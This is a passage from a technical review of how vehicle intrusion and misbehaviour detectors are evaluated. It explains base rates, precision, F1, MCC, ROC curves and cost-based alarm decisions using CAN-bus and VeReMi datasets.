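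Lampe and Meng reach a more favorable conclusion because many of their other scores are averages over both classes. Each average combines a score for detecting attacks with a score for detecting normal frames, weighted by the number of frames in each class. When 97.45 percent of frames are normal, a detector that never raises an alarm identifies every normal frame but no attacks. Its F1 is 0.987 for normal frames and 0 for attacks, so its weighted average is 0.9745 × 0.987, or 0.962.

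Lampe and Meng report this F1 for BIRCH, a clustering method, on the new car with familiar attacks, and rank the method first in that test. Its accuracy, precision and recall also match those of a detector that never raises an alarm, so it almost certainly caught no attacks. In another part of the benchmark, BIRCH and a linear support vector machine behave the same way and have the same accuracy, 0.9784, but one has an F1 of 0.97 and the other an F1 of 0 because they were scored differently.

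Lampe and Meng suggest that new cars may be harder for detectors than new attacks, because the average F1 was lowest for new cars with familiar attacks. This is weak evidence, because the average mixes the two kinds of score. The scores that count only attacks fall sharply in both cases. On new attacks against a familiar car, none of the six detectors scored this way had an F1 above 0.004. Lampe and Meng used standard methods that they had not tuned rigorously, and better methods may transfer better.

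Recordings also differ in how varied their normal traffic is. Lampe and Meng note that the HCRL Car-Hacking dataset, which an earlier review called the most widely used for testing CAN detectors, comes from a parked car with its engine running. Such a recording contains no braking, cornering or changes of speed. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* warns that high scores on one dataset may not carry over to another vehicle, network or operating condition.

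### Messages between vehicles

Testing detectors of false position messages on real roads would require hundreds of vehicles with radios, some of them sending false positions, so researchers usually use the simulated VeReMi dataset instead. To build it, Van der Heijden and colleagues ran 225 simulations of 100 seconds each, with about 35 to 520 vehicles. Attacking vehicles report a fixed position, a random position, their true position shifted by a fixed or random distance, or positions that make them appear to have stopped.

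The simulations start at only three times of day, so each start time is used in 75 runs, with different attackers and random seeds. The normal driving probably overlaps a good deal across runs, so the dataset is less varied than one would expect from its 39 million received messages.

One of the four simple checks the researchers tested flags a vehicle that has hardly moved since its last message. Against attackers who shift their reported position by a fixed distance, its precision in dense traffic was 0.3 at every threshold. Since 30 percent of the vehicles were attackers, it did no better than picking messages at random. The check is more useful against a vehicle that falsely reports having stopped, but it would also flag legitimate cars waiting at a red light.

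An average false-positive rate can therefore hide large differences between vehicles. Van der Heijden and colleagues measured them with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here xᵢ is the false-positive rate that vehicle i experiences as a receiver, n is the number of vehicles and μ is their average rate. If four cars each have a rate of 1 percent, G is 0. If three have no false alarms and the fourth has a rate of 4 percent, the average is still 1 percent but G is 0.75. In dense traffic, G was very high for false alarms from the check for vehicles that have hardly moved. Some drivers would rarely see a false alarm, while others, perhaps those near queues, would see many.

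Soon after VeReMi appeared, Le and Maple reported a precision of up to 99.7 percent and a recall of about 99 percent in *Shadows Don't Lie*. Their detector takes between three and ten consecutive positions from a vehicle and searches a database of honest journeys for the most similar path. It also checks whether a vehicle that claims to be moving keeps reporting the same position. A standard classifier then decides from these comparisons whether the vehicle is honest. Precision was highest with three positions and fell to 96.8 percent with ten.

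Le and Maple also published a more detailed breakdown of results for a version that used six positions and named the type of attack. This version labelled 1.75 percent of normal sequences as attacks. If messages arrived once a second and a receiver checked the latest six positions each time, each honest vehicle nearby would set off about 63 false alarms an hour. In VeReMi's densest traffic, a vehicle receives messages from roughly 100 others, so it would raise nearly two false alarms a second. Many would be repeats, because consecutive sequences share five of their six positions. Some honest vehicles would still look like persistent attackers, and they could lose their credentials if the system revokes them after repeated reports.

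The test also favoured honest drivers. Le and Maple used 80 percent of the simulations to build the database and 20 percent for testing, and both parts covered the same streets at the same times of day. An honest car could therefore nearly always find a close match in the database, though a real driver on a new road or a detour might not.

Researchers still use VeReMi, mostly in an extended version. According to *MistralBSM* (2024), this version simulates 1.61 square kilometres of Luxembourg from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 2 to 4 p.m. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) lists 19 types of attack in it and reports that 30 percent of vehicles misbehave in every simulation.

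Experimenters can change even the share of attack messages. *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Software-defined VANET using Federated Learning with BERT* (2024) selected 50,000 normal messages and about 150,000 attack messages from VeReMi. With three attack messages for every normal one, a detector that flags every message has a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. The next table gives the same two baselines for the other datasets.

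| Test data | Attacked share | Accuracy with no alarms | F1 with constant alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Corolla bench | 1.3–37.5% of frames | 0.63–0.99 | 0.03–0.55 |
| Blevins and colleagues, ROAD | 3.9% of frames | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Lampe and Meng, tests in the table above | 0.1–2.6% of frames | 0.97–0.999 | 0.002–0.05 |
| Extended VeReMi | 30% of vehicles | about 0.70 | about 0.46 |
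| VeReMi, reselected | 75% of messages | 0.25 | 0.86 |

An F1 of 0.5 would thus be a real achievement on ROAD and worse than useless on the reselected VeReMi messages.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (September 2026) used VeReMi to study incomplete messages. Buildings, large vehicles and radio faults often cause gaps in what a receiver knows, so the problem occurs in ordinary traffic as well as during attacks. Their detector learns by trial and error. It is rewarded for correct decisions and penalized for mistakes, more heavily for a miss than for a false alarm.

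With complete data, the detector's F1 was between 0.97 and 1.00 for four kinds of false message and 0.82 for delayed messages. When the researchers deleted 20 percent of the values at random, F1 for vehicles that claim a fixed position fell from 0.98 to 0.58, and accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.82. When the missing values followed a pattern, F1 for the same attack stayed above 0.9.

Sedar and Kalalas report accuracy and F1 but not the false-positive rate, which can't be calculated from those two scores without knowing the share of attacked samples. If 30 percent of the samples were attacked, an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.58 would mean that the detector missed more than half the attacks and flagged at most about 2 percent of normal samples. If 20 percent were attacked, the same scores would mean that it flagged about 13 percent of normal samples.

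Newer datasets address some of VeReMi's other limits. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes VeReMi NextGen, which has 15 attacks, several driver profiles, city and motorway scenarios, and a fixed split between training and test data. The paper also presents a simulation in which vehicles react to the messages they receive. The original VeReMi contains only logs, so its cars cannot brake in response to an alarm, and the dataset cannot show how that braking would affect the cars behind.

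### How much normal driving a test needs

A detector that raises no false alarm in three hours of normal driving, about as much as ROAD contains, may still have a true false-alarm rate well above zero. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in three hours is e^(−3λ), which is 5 percent for λ = 1. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about one false alarm an hour, which for many commuters would mean one every day.

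The same result looks excellent when expressed per frame. Three hours at 2,000 frames a second contain 21.6 million frames. With no false alarms in that time, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 0.000014 percent of frames, which is equivalent to one false alarm an hour.

If a detector runs for T hours without a false alarm, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/T an hour. The 71 minutes of road driving in ROAD could lower this limit to 2.5 an hour, and the 13 hours from the four cars in can-train-and-test could lower it to about one every four hours. Showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without any. The test hours must also be separate from the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. If two of ROAD's three hours are used for that, only one is left for the test, and the limit rises to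 three an hour.

These limits apply only to driving like that in the recording. Three quiet hours in one car are little evidence of how a detector will perform in another model, on a snowy road or when a mechanic plugs in a diagnostic tool. False alarms also tend to come in clusters, as when an unusual manoeuvre triggers alarms in several consecutive windows, so a recording should cover many separate trips rather than one long one. Simulation can supply any number of hours, but only of situations its designers included.

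A short recording can show that a detector raises too many false alarms much more easily than it can show that the rate is acceptably low. Twelve minutes of ROAD were enough to show that a detector with 98.6 percent precision and 99.2 percent recall raised far too many false alarms for use in a car. If it had raised none in those twelve minutes, its true false-alarm rate could still have been about 15 an hour.

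## Probability: what an alarm means when attacks are rare

Li and colleagues' detector for ACC cars had a precision of 0.78 in a test where half the windows contained an attack. On the road nearly all windows are normal, so nearly all its alarms would be false even if its detection and false-alarm rates were the same as in the test.

### Precision at different base rates

Suppose a detector judges N windows. Write b for the base rate, r for the recall and f for the false-positive rate. An attack is under way in bN of the windows, and the detector flags r × bN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N windows are normal, and the detector flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms cancels N and leaves

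precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. For the ACC detector with 2-second windows, recall (r) is 1.00 and the false alarm rate (f) is 0.28. If half the windows contain an attack, as in the test, precision is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.14), or 0.78. If 1 window in 100 contains one, precision is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.277), or about 3.5 percent.

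The table assumes a recall of 1.00 throughout. The 18 percent column corresponds to the same detector with 6-second windows.

| Base rate | f = 28% | f = 18% | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0055 | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 0.00056 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
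| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000036 | 0.0000056 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one alarm in 2,800 from the 2-second version is real. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must be as rare as real ones, so f(1 − b) must equal rb. This requires a false-positive rate of 0.0001/0.9999, or about 0.01 percent, which is 2,800 times lower than the 2-second version's 28 percent. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the rate must be about 0.001 percent.

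The theorem is simpler when written with odds:

odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before the alarm × r/f

For this detector, r/f is 1/0.28, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 3.6. That is some evidence, but an attack is still very unlikely if the odds started at 1 to 9,999.

With a recall of 1.00, a window without an alarm is almost certainly normal. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a driver with no detector could assume that every window is normal and be right 99.99 percent of the time.

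### The same problem in computer networks

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for a small office with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The computers write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, which are log entries of what users and programs do. Attackers try to break in once or twice a day, and each attempt leaves traces in about 10 records. With two attempts a day, the base rate is

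b = 2 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

Even with a recall of 1.00, the false-positive rate then has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. If recall falls to 0.7, precision drops only from 67 to 58 percent, but if the false-positive rate rises tenfold instead, precision drops to 17 percent.

Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the office has 100,000 events a day. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces 100 false alarms a day alongside at most two real ones, for a precision of about 2 percent. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise attacks, limits how useful a detector can be.

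When attacks are much rarer than false alarms, precision is close to rb/f, so halving the recall lowers precision as much as doubling the false-positive rate. But recall has less room to improve. Raising it from 0.7 to its maximum of 1.00 increases precision by at most 43 percent, whereas the false-positive rate can fall by a factor of thousands. The ACC detector already has a recall of 1.00, so any further gain in precision has to come from fewer false alarms.

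In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson also compared the requirement with published test results. All the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature detectors came close to the target. In one large evaluation, detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but did not raise more false alarms. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the normal traffic, a weakness the ACC detector's test shares.

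Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise for a much larger network:

1. The network receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a real figure from 2011. At an average of 871 bytes per packet, that is about 120 million packets an hour.
2. The detector wrongly flags 0.37 percent of packets, which is about 443,000 false alarms an hour.
3. One analyst can examine 12 alarms an hour, so about 37,000 analysts have to be on duty.
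4. With four shifts, the network needs about 148,000 analysts.

The result is absurd partly because Erbacher assumes that a person examines every flagged packet separately. Erbacher accepts that detectors that judge whole sessions are less of a problem. Some researchers argue that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher replies that nobody has validated this. Software could also merge duplicate alarms. In a survey that Erbacher cites, security executives who received more than 10,000 alerts a month considered 64 percent redundant. Removing those would cut the work by a factor of about three, but a single analyst could cope only if software removed all but one in 37,000 alarms.

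Erbacher also found papers that use "false alarm rate" for different quantities, including the share of alarms that are false and the share of attacks that the detector misses. Only the false-positive rate can serve as f in Bayes' theorem.

### How often vehicles come under attack

Axelsson admitted that the base rate in these calculations was subjective and called for measurements. There are still no good measurements for vehicles, so an obvious objection to the whole argument is that nobody knows the real base rate.

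An attack rate of 1 in 10,000 windows would mean a lot of attacks. Ten thousand 2-second windows are about 5.6 hours of driving. If each attack lasted 50 seconds, like the simulated delay attack, each car would experience one attack every 139 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience two or three attacks a year.

Nothing in the recent evidence suggests that attacks on moving cars are anywhere near this common. In McManus's *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* (2026), Tamás Pentz, head of intelligence at the Hungarian vehicle security testing company PCA Cyber Security, says that most vulnerabilities currently appear only in research. He says there are no records of criminals exploiting them in such attacks, either because they lack the technology or because it wouldn't pay. Jervis, in *Could cyber criminals hack your car?* for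 the British magazine Auto Express, also notes that few remote-control attacks have occurred so far. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) argues that an attacker would have to defeat several layers of security to reach the steering or brakes, and that data theft and disabling whole fleets are more realistic threats.

Attacks on the car industry in general are much more common. Upstream's *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026) counts 494 publicly reported incidents worldwide in 2025. The count excludes incidents that companies kept quiet, and Upstream has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security systems for connected vehicles. About 44 percent of the attacks involved ransomware, and 68 percent of the incidents involved data or privacy breaches. Many of these would not affect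 a car's speed or its gap to the car ahead. In one mid-2025 case, however, attackers used the cars' companion app to lock owners out and control the ignition and door locks, then demanded a ransom.

Thieves also attack parked cars. McManus describes a 2023 theft in which thieves took control of a security researcher's car through the wiring behind a headlight. Lampe and Meng recorded data from stationary cars partly because of attacks like this. Such attacks matter for a detector on the CAN bus, but a detector that monitors how a car follows traffic has no data until the car moves.

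Data on known vulnerabilities give an idea of where attackers could get in, but not of how often they attack. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026), for example, covers 649 exploitable vulnerabilities, 37.8 percent of them in cloud platforms and 32.0 percent in infotainment systems.

We can still make a deliberately high estimate of the base rate. Suppose each of Upstream's 494 incidents had included 50-second attacks on 1,000 moving cars, which would total about 12 million attacked 2-second windows. Jervis puts the number of connected cars on the road at more than 19 million. If each drives for an hour a day, they produce about 12.5 trillion windows a year, so the base rate would be about one in a million. The true rate is probably far lower, because the world has many more connected cars than that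 and most of the incidents involved nothing like an attack on 1,000 moving cars. Even at one in a million, only about one in 280,000 alarms from the ACC detector would be real.

The main reason to doubt that attacks are rare is that some may go unnoticed. In NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Hackers could take control of cars and kill millions, ministers warned*, the software researcher Justin Cappos suggests that hackers could already be causing crashes without the authorities realising it, because nobody looks for the evidence. This is a fair point, but for half the detector's alarms to be real, about 22 percent of all driving, or 13 minutes of every hour, would have to be under attack, and drivers would surely have noticed that.

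The detector could not measure a low base rate of attacks either. If 1 window in 10,000 contained an attack, the share of windows it flags would rise from 28 percent to 28.007 percent. That rise is too small to detect when the false-positive rate is only known to be between 25 and 31 percent.

### Attacks in campaigns

Attacks arrive at an uneven rate. A flaw in a shared app or server can expose every car that depends on it on the same day. McManus gives the example of Delta, a Russian maker of car alarms. After hackers attacked its computer systems in January 2026, some owners could not unlock or start their cars with the app. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes flaws, since fixed, that let hackers unlock and start every connected vehicle from the two companies.

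During an attack campaign, the base rate for the affected model can be far above the yearly average. Suppose 10,000 cars of one model are on the road and an attacker attacks 100 of them. The base rate is 1 in 100 while the attack lasts, and precision rises to 3.5 percent. A driver who gets an alarm should still assume it is false.

Someone who sees the alarms from all 10,000 cars can tell more easily whether an attack is under way. Without an attack, the detector flags about 2,800 cars in any 2-second window. With 100 cars under attack, it flags about 2,872. The increase is 72 rather than 100 because 28 of the attacked cars would have raised false alarms anyway. If all false alarms were independent, the number of flagged cars would typically vary by about 45 from one window to the next, and the average over a minute by only about 8, so an increase of 72 that lasted a minute would be obvious.

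But false alarms are correlated across the fleet, because all the cars run the same software and rain or the evening rush hour could affect many of them at once. The attack raises the share of flagged windows from 28 to 28.7 percent, and a change in the weather could easily do the same. To tell the two apart, the fleet's operator would need to know precisely how many false alarms to expect in each kind of traffic. A campaign is much easier to notice if the detector rarely raises false alarms.

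### Counting separate alarms

The number of false alarms hardly depends on the base rate of attacks. The ACC detector wrongly flags about 504 of the 1,800 two-second windows in an hour, or about 108 of the 600 six-second windows, whether there are no attacks or one window in 10,000 contains one.

These numbers change if the windows overlap. The ACC detector receives 30 readings a second and could start a new 2-second window at each one. It would then classify 108,000 windows an hour and, at the same false-positive rate, flag about 30,000. Each window shares 59 of its 60 readings with the next, so the detector would flag long runs of consecutive windows, and a driver would experience each run as one alarm.

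Consecutive windows that don't overlap can also form runs. If the errors were independent, a new run would start whenever a flagged window followed an unflagged one. That would happen 1,800 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 363, times an hour. In practice, whatever makes one normal window look suspicious, such as a stretch of stop-and-go traffic, will often affect the next few as well. The runs are then longer and fewer:

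| Average length of a false alarm | Separate false alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds (independent errors) | 363 |
| 30 seconds | 34 |
| 5 minutes | 3.4 |
| 17 minutes | 1 |

Grouping reduces the number of alarms but not the total time the alarm is on, which is nearly 17 minutes of each hour in every row.

Real alarms come in runs too. Häckel, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles*, fitted a Seat Ateca with network anomaly detectors and tested them with an attack that flooded the network for 134 seconds. A detector judged the car's video stream every 0.1 seconds, so they expected about 1,340 correct reports from that one attack. Merging these reports into one incident makes sense, but if false alarms come in short runs, merging reduces the number of real alarms far more than the number of false ones.

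The unit chosen for the calculation can therefore change precision a great deal. Consider a car that makes two half-hour trips every day and comes under attack once in a year, for 50 seconds. The ACC detector with 2-second windows would produce these results, if its errors were independent:

| What counts as one alarm | Real alarms in a year | False alarms in a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
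| A flagged window | 25 | about 184,000 | 1 in 7,400 |
| A run of flagged windows | 1 | about 132,000 | 1 in 132,000 |
| A trip with any flagged window | 1 | 729 | 1 in 730 |

Precision is ten times higher by trip than by window, but the detector flags every trip, so its alarms can't identify which trip contained the attack. Axelsson recognised this problem and suggested that different detectors and kinds of intrusion may need different units. The ACC detector's precision is far from acceptable whichever unit is used, although the exact figure means little unless the unit is stated.

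Other evidence can reduce the number of alarms that reach a person. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) proposes rules for detecting misuse of diagnostic messages. Failed diagnostic requests also occur in normal use, so the vehicle counts them and reports only when the count passes a threshold. Engineers then adjust the rules using false alarms from test vehicles. Some checks, such as whether a request fits the car's configuration, need records kept on the manufacturer's servers. Counting failures works best when occasional failures are normal and repeated ones are not. Counting alarms, or requiring repeated alarms before acting, would help the ACC detector much less if ordinary traffic set off long runs of them.

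In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, the ACC detector would flag an unmanageable number of normal 2-second windows, about 50 million a day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the cost of handling security alerts, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at close to 1,000. To stay below 1,000 false alarms a day, this fleet would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0006 percent, or one false alarm per 100 hours of driving. At the same rate, 19 million cars would still send 190,000 false alarms a day.

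A central team also takes time to respond. In a prototype by Häckel and colleagues, the car stopped attacks in 257 to 328 milliseconds on its own, and in 2.2 to 2.7 seconds when the data went through a cloud defence centre. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 8 to 10 metres in the shorter time and 65 to 81 metres in the longer one. The longer time is enough for an automatic comparison with other cars, but not for an analyst to read the logs.

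## Measurement and decision theory: reading accuracy, precision, recall and F1 together

On a road where 1 window in 10,000 contains an attack, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.99 percent accurate but catches no attacks. The ACC detector with 2-second windows would be only 72 percent accurate on the same road, but it catches almost every attack.

Li and colleagues write that higher accuracy and F1 generally indicate a better detector. This rule of thumb is reasonable for detectors tested on the same data only if misses and false alarms do similar harm and attacks are about as common on the road as in the test, and neither condition is likely to hold for cars.

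### What each score leaves out

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that if every error costs half a unit, accuracy equals 1 minus twice the average cost. In their survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common score at two of the conferences, where more than half the papers used it.

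The silent program reaches 99.99 percent accuracy by labelling everything as normal. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that this is often the right thing to do when attacks are rare and the only goal is to make few errors. If a miss really did no more harm than a false alarm, a carmaker would do best to leave the detector out.

A detector that always raises an alarm has perfect recall, and one that raises a single alarm, for a real attack, has perfect precision no matter how many other attacks it misses. By Bayes' theorem, precision also changes with the base rate of attacks, while recall and the false-positive rate need not.

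F1 combines precision and recall, but very different detectors can have the same F1. Suppose a test contains 100 attacks. One detector catches all of them and raises 50 false alarms, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.00. Another raises no false alarms but misses 33 attacks, for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.67. Both have an F1 of 0.80, but someone who wants to prevent crashes would choose the first, while someone who has to answer the alarms would choose the second.

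An F1 of 0.80 also has no obvious meaning. Hand (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, suggests converting it to F1/(2 − F1), which equals TP/(TP + FP + FN). In the example this is 0.67, which means the detector correctly flagged two-thirds of all the samples that were attacked, flagged or both.

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) calls F1 unsuitable for most purposes. *Evaluation* (2020) lists three faults that F1 shares with precision and recall: they ignore how well a detector handles normal samples, they carry over the base rate of the test data, and they don't account for what guessing would achieve. F1 comes from research on search engines, where it makes sense to leave out the true negatives because the number of irrelevant pages a search correctly excluded doesn't matter. In a car, most of a detector's job is to raise no alarm during normal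 driving, and F1 leaves out those true negatives.

### F-beta and the Matthews correlation coefficient

F-beta is a version of F1 that can give misses more weight:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, F-beta is (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP), so one miss weighs as much as β² false alarms. With β = 2, a miss counts as four false alarms. On Li and colleagues' test data, changing from F1 to F2 raises the ACC detector's score from 0.88 to 0.95 and the constant alarm's score from 0.67 to 0.83, so the ACC detector's lead shrinks. F-beta requires researchers to choose a weight, but it still leaves out true negatives and changes with the base rate.

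The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. If a detector never raises an alarm, or always raises one, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0. Reporting 0 is an advantage over F1, which can be high for a detector that always raises an alarm.

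The next table compares these two baselines with the ACC detector and a hypothetical detector that raises fewer alarms, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent.

| Detector | Accuracy, half attacked | Accuracy, 1 in 10,000 | F1, half attacked | F1, 1 in 10,000 | MCC, half attacked | MCC, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 50% | 99.99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant alarm | 50% | 0.01% | 0.67 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
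| ACC detector, 2 s | 86% | 72% | 0.88 | 0.0007 | 0.75 | 0.016 |
| Quieter detector | 95% | 99.1% | 0.94 | 0.020 | 0.89 | 0.094 |

The MCC falls almost as sharply as F1 when attacks become rare. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, found the same in simulations. The G-mean, the square root of recall × (1 − false-positive rate), stays constant, and for the ACC detector it is 0.85 at any base rate. But it doesn't show that only one alarm in 2,800 is real at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Stable scores are useful for comparing detectors across datasets, but someone who has to respond to alarms needs a score that changes with the base rate.

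### Curves over all thresholds

All these scores describe a detector at one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. For the fifteen invented scores in the first section, the attacked sample scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs and ties in one, so the area is 0.91. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate.

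Researchers disagree about which curve to use when events are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated classifiers at five levels of skill and recommended precision-recall curves when one class is rare. They mainly argue that two classifiers can have equal ROC areas even if one does much better among the highest-scoring samples, which matter most when positives are rare.

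Richardson and colleagues defend the ROC curve. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 samples, of which 50, 10 or 1 percent were positive, and repeated this 1,000 times. The ROC area stayed the same at all three base rates, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. In another simulation, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 when 1 sample in 10 was positive and 0.39 when 1 in 100 was. They accept the point about the highest-scoring samples, but recommend addressing it by measuring only the part of the ROC area where the false-positive rate is below some limit, such as 10 percent. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, also reject the claim that the precision-recall area is generally better for rare events. They add that this metric can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives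 are more common.

Richardson and colleagues are right that anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the ROC curve. For cars, though, even their 10 percent limit on the false-positive rate is far too high, because with 2-second windows it would allow 180 false alarms per hour. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent lies a hundredth of a millimetre from the left edge, so almost all the area under the curve comes from thresholds that no carmaker could use. Recall at one false alarm per hour, per 10 hours and per 100 hours would be a more useful measure. Precision-recall curves make the problem easier to see, but only if researchers recalculate them for a realistic base rate.

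### When to act on an alarm

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what its errors cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C_F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_M the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to act on a real attack. Acting on the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pC_M. Acting is cheaper if (1 − p)C_F < pC_M, which rearranges to

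p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and notes that it can be right to act on something that is probably false. A bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the car should respond to any alarm with at least a 1 percent chance of being real.

A detector with low precision can therefore still be worth using if a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the ACC detector has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being real, so responding makes sense only if a miss is at least 2,800 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of one in a million, a miss would have to be 280,000 times as harmful.

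Cost estimates can wrongly leave out the cost of responding to a real attack. Elkan criticises a similar mistake in a bank-loan dataset, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. Similarly, if a car responds to an alarm by stopping on the hard shoulder for ten minutes, the driver loses that time whether or not the attack is real. If D is the cost of stopping and H is the harm from an attack that nobody stops, the car should stop if p > D/H. In the formula above, C_F is then D, and C_M is H − D because a miss avoids the cost of stopping. If stopping prevents only half the harm, H should be halved.

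The rule also needs a probability, and most anomaly detectors produce only a score. A classifier trained on labelled attacks may give a probability, but it depends on the base rate of attacks in the training data. Elkan shows how to correct it. The simplest way is to multiply the classifier's odds by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. If half the training windows contained attacks and the classifier gives a window a 99 percent chance of being attacked, the odds are 99 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 percent.

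### Two detectors compared by cost

The same costs can be used to choose between detectors. The expected cost per window is

(1 − b) × f × C_F + b × (1 − r) × C_M

where b is again the base rate, f the false-positive rate and r the recall. In 10,000 windows with one attacked window, the ACC detector raises 2,800 false alarms and misses nothing, if its recall is exactly 1.00. The quieter detector raises 90 false alarms and misses 0.1 attacked windows on average. Choosing the ACC detector thus means accepting 2,710 more false alarms to catch another tenth of an attacked window. It is cheaper only if a miss costs more than about 27,100 times as much as a false alarm.

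The table gives the cost per 10,000 windows, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

| A miss costs, in false alarms | No detector | Quieter detector | ACC detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 91 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 190 | 2,800 |
| 27,100 | 27,100 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,090 | 2,800 |

Below a ratio of 100, using no detector gives the lowest expected cost. Between 100 and 27,100 the quieter detector is best, and above that the ACC detector is. Nobody knows the true ratio for cars, but an engineer may be confident that it is in the thousands, which is enough to choose the quieter detector. When costs are uncertain, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging a detector's expected cost over the plausible range instead of picking one value.

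The ACC detector would also score higher on F-beta, but only if β were at least about 156. F2, which some researchers report to emphasise recall, gives recall far less weight than that.

The break-even ratio depends on the base rate. In a test where half the windows are attacked, the ACC detector has the lower expected cost once a miss costs 2.7 times as much as a false alarm. If one window in a million is attacked, that ratio rises to 2.7 million. Ling and Sheng note that base rates and costs are interchangeable, since doubling the share of attacks has the same effect as doubling the cost of each miss. Using a balanced test set with equal costs therefore amounts to assuming that, on a road with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a miss costs about 10,000 times as much as a false alarm.

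These figures count missed windows, but an attack usually lasts for many windows; a 50-second attack fills 25. If the quieter detector's misses were independent, it would miss the first window in one attack out of ten and would almost never miss all 25. Its lower recall would then delay detection by only a fraction of a second on average, leaving little reason to prefer the ACC detector. If the quieter detector instead misses one kind of attack completely, its lower recall means that whole attacks go undetected. A recall of 0.90 is consistent with either case, so researchers should report how many whole attacks a detector missed.

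### Putting recall or false alarms first

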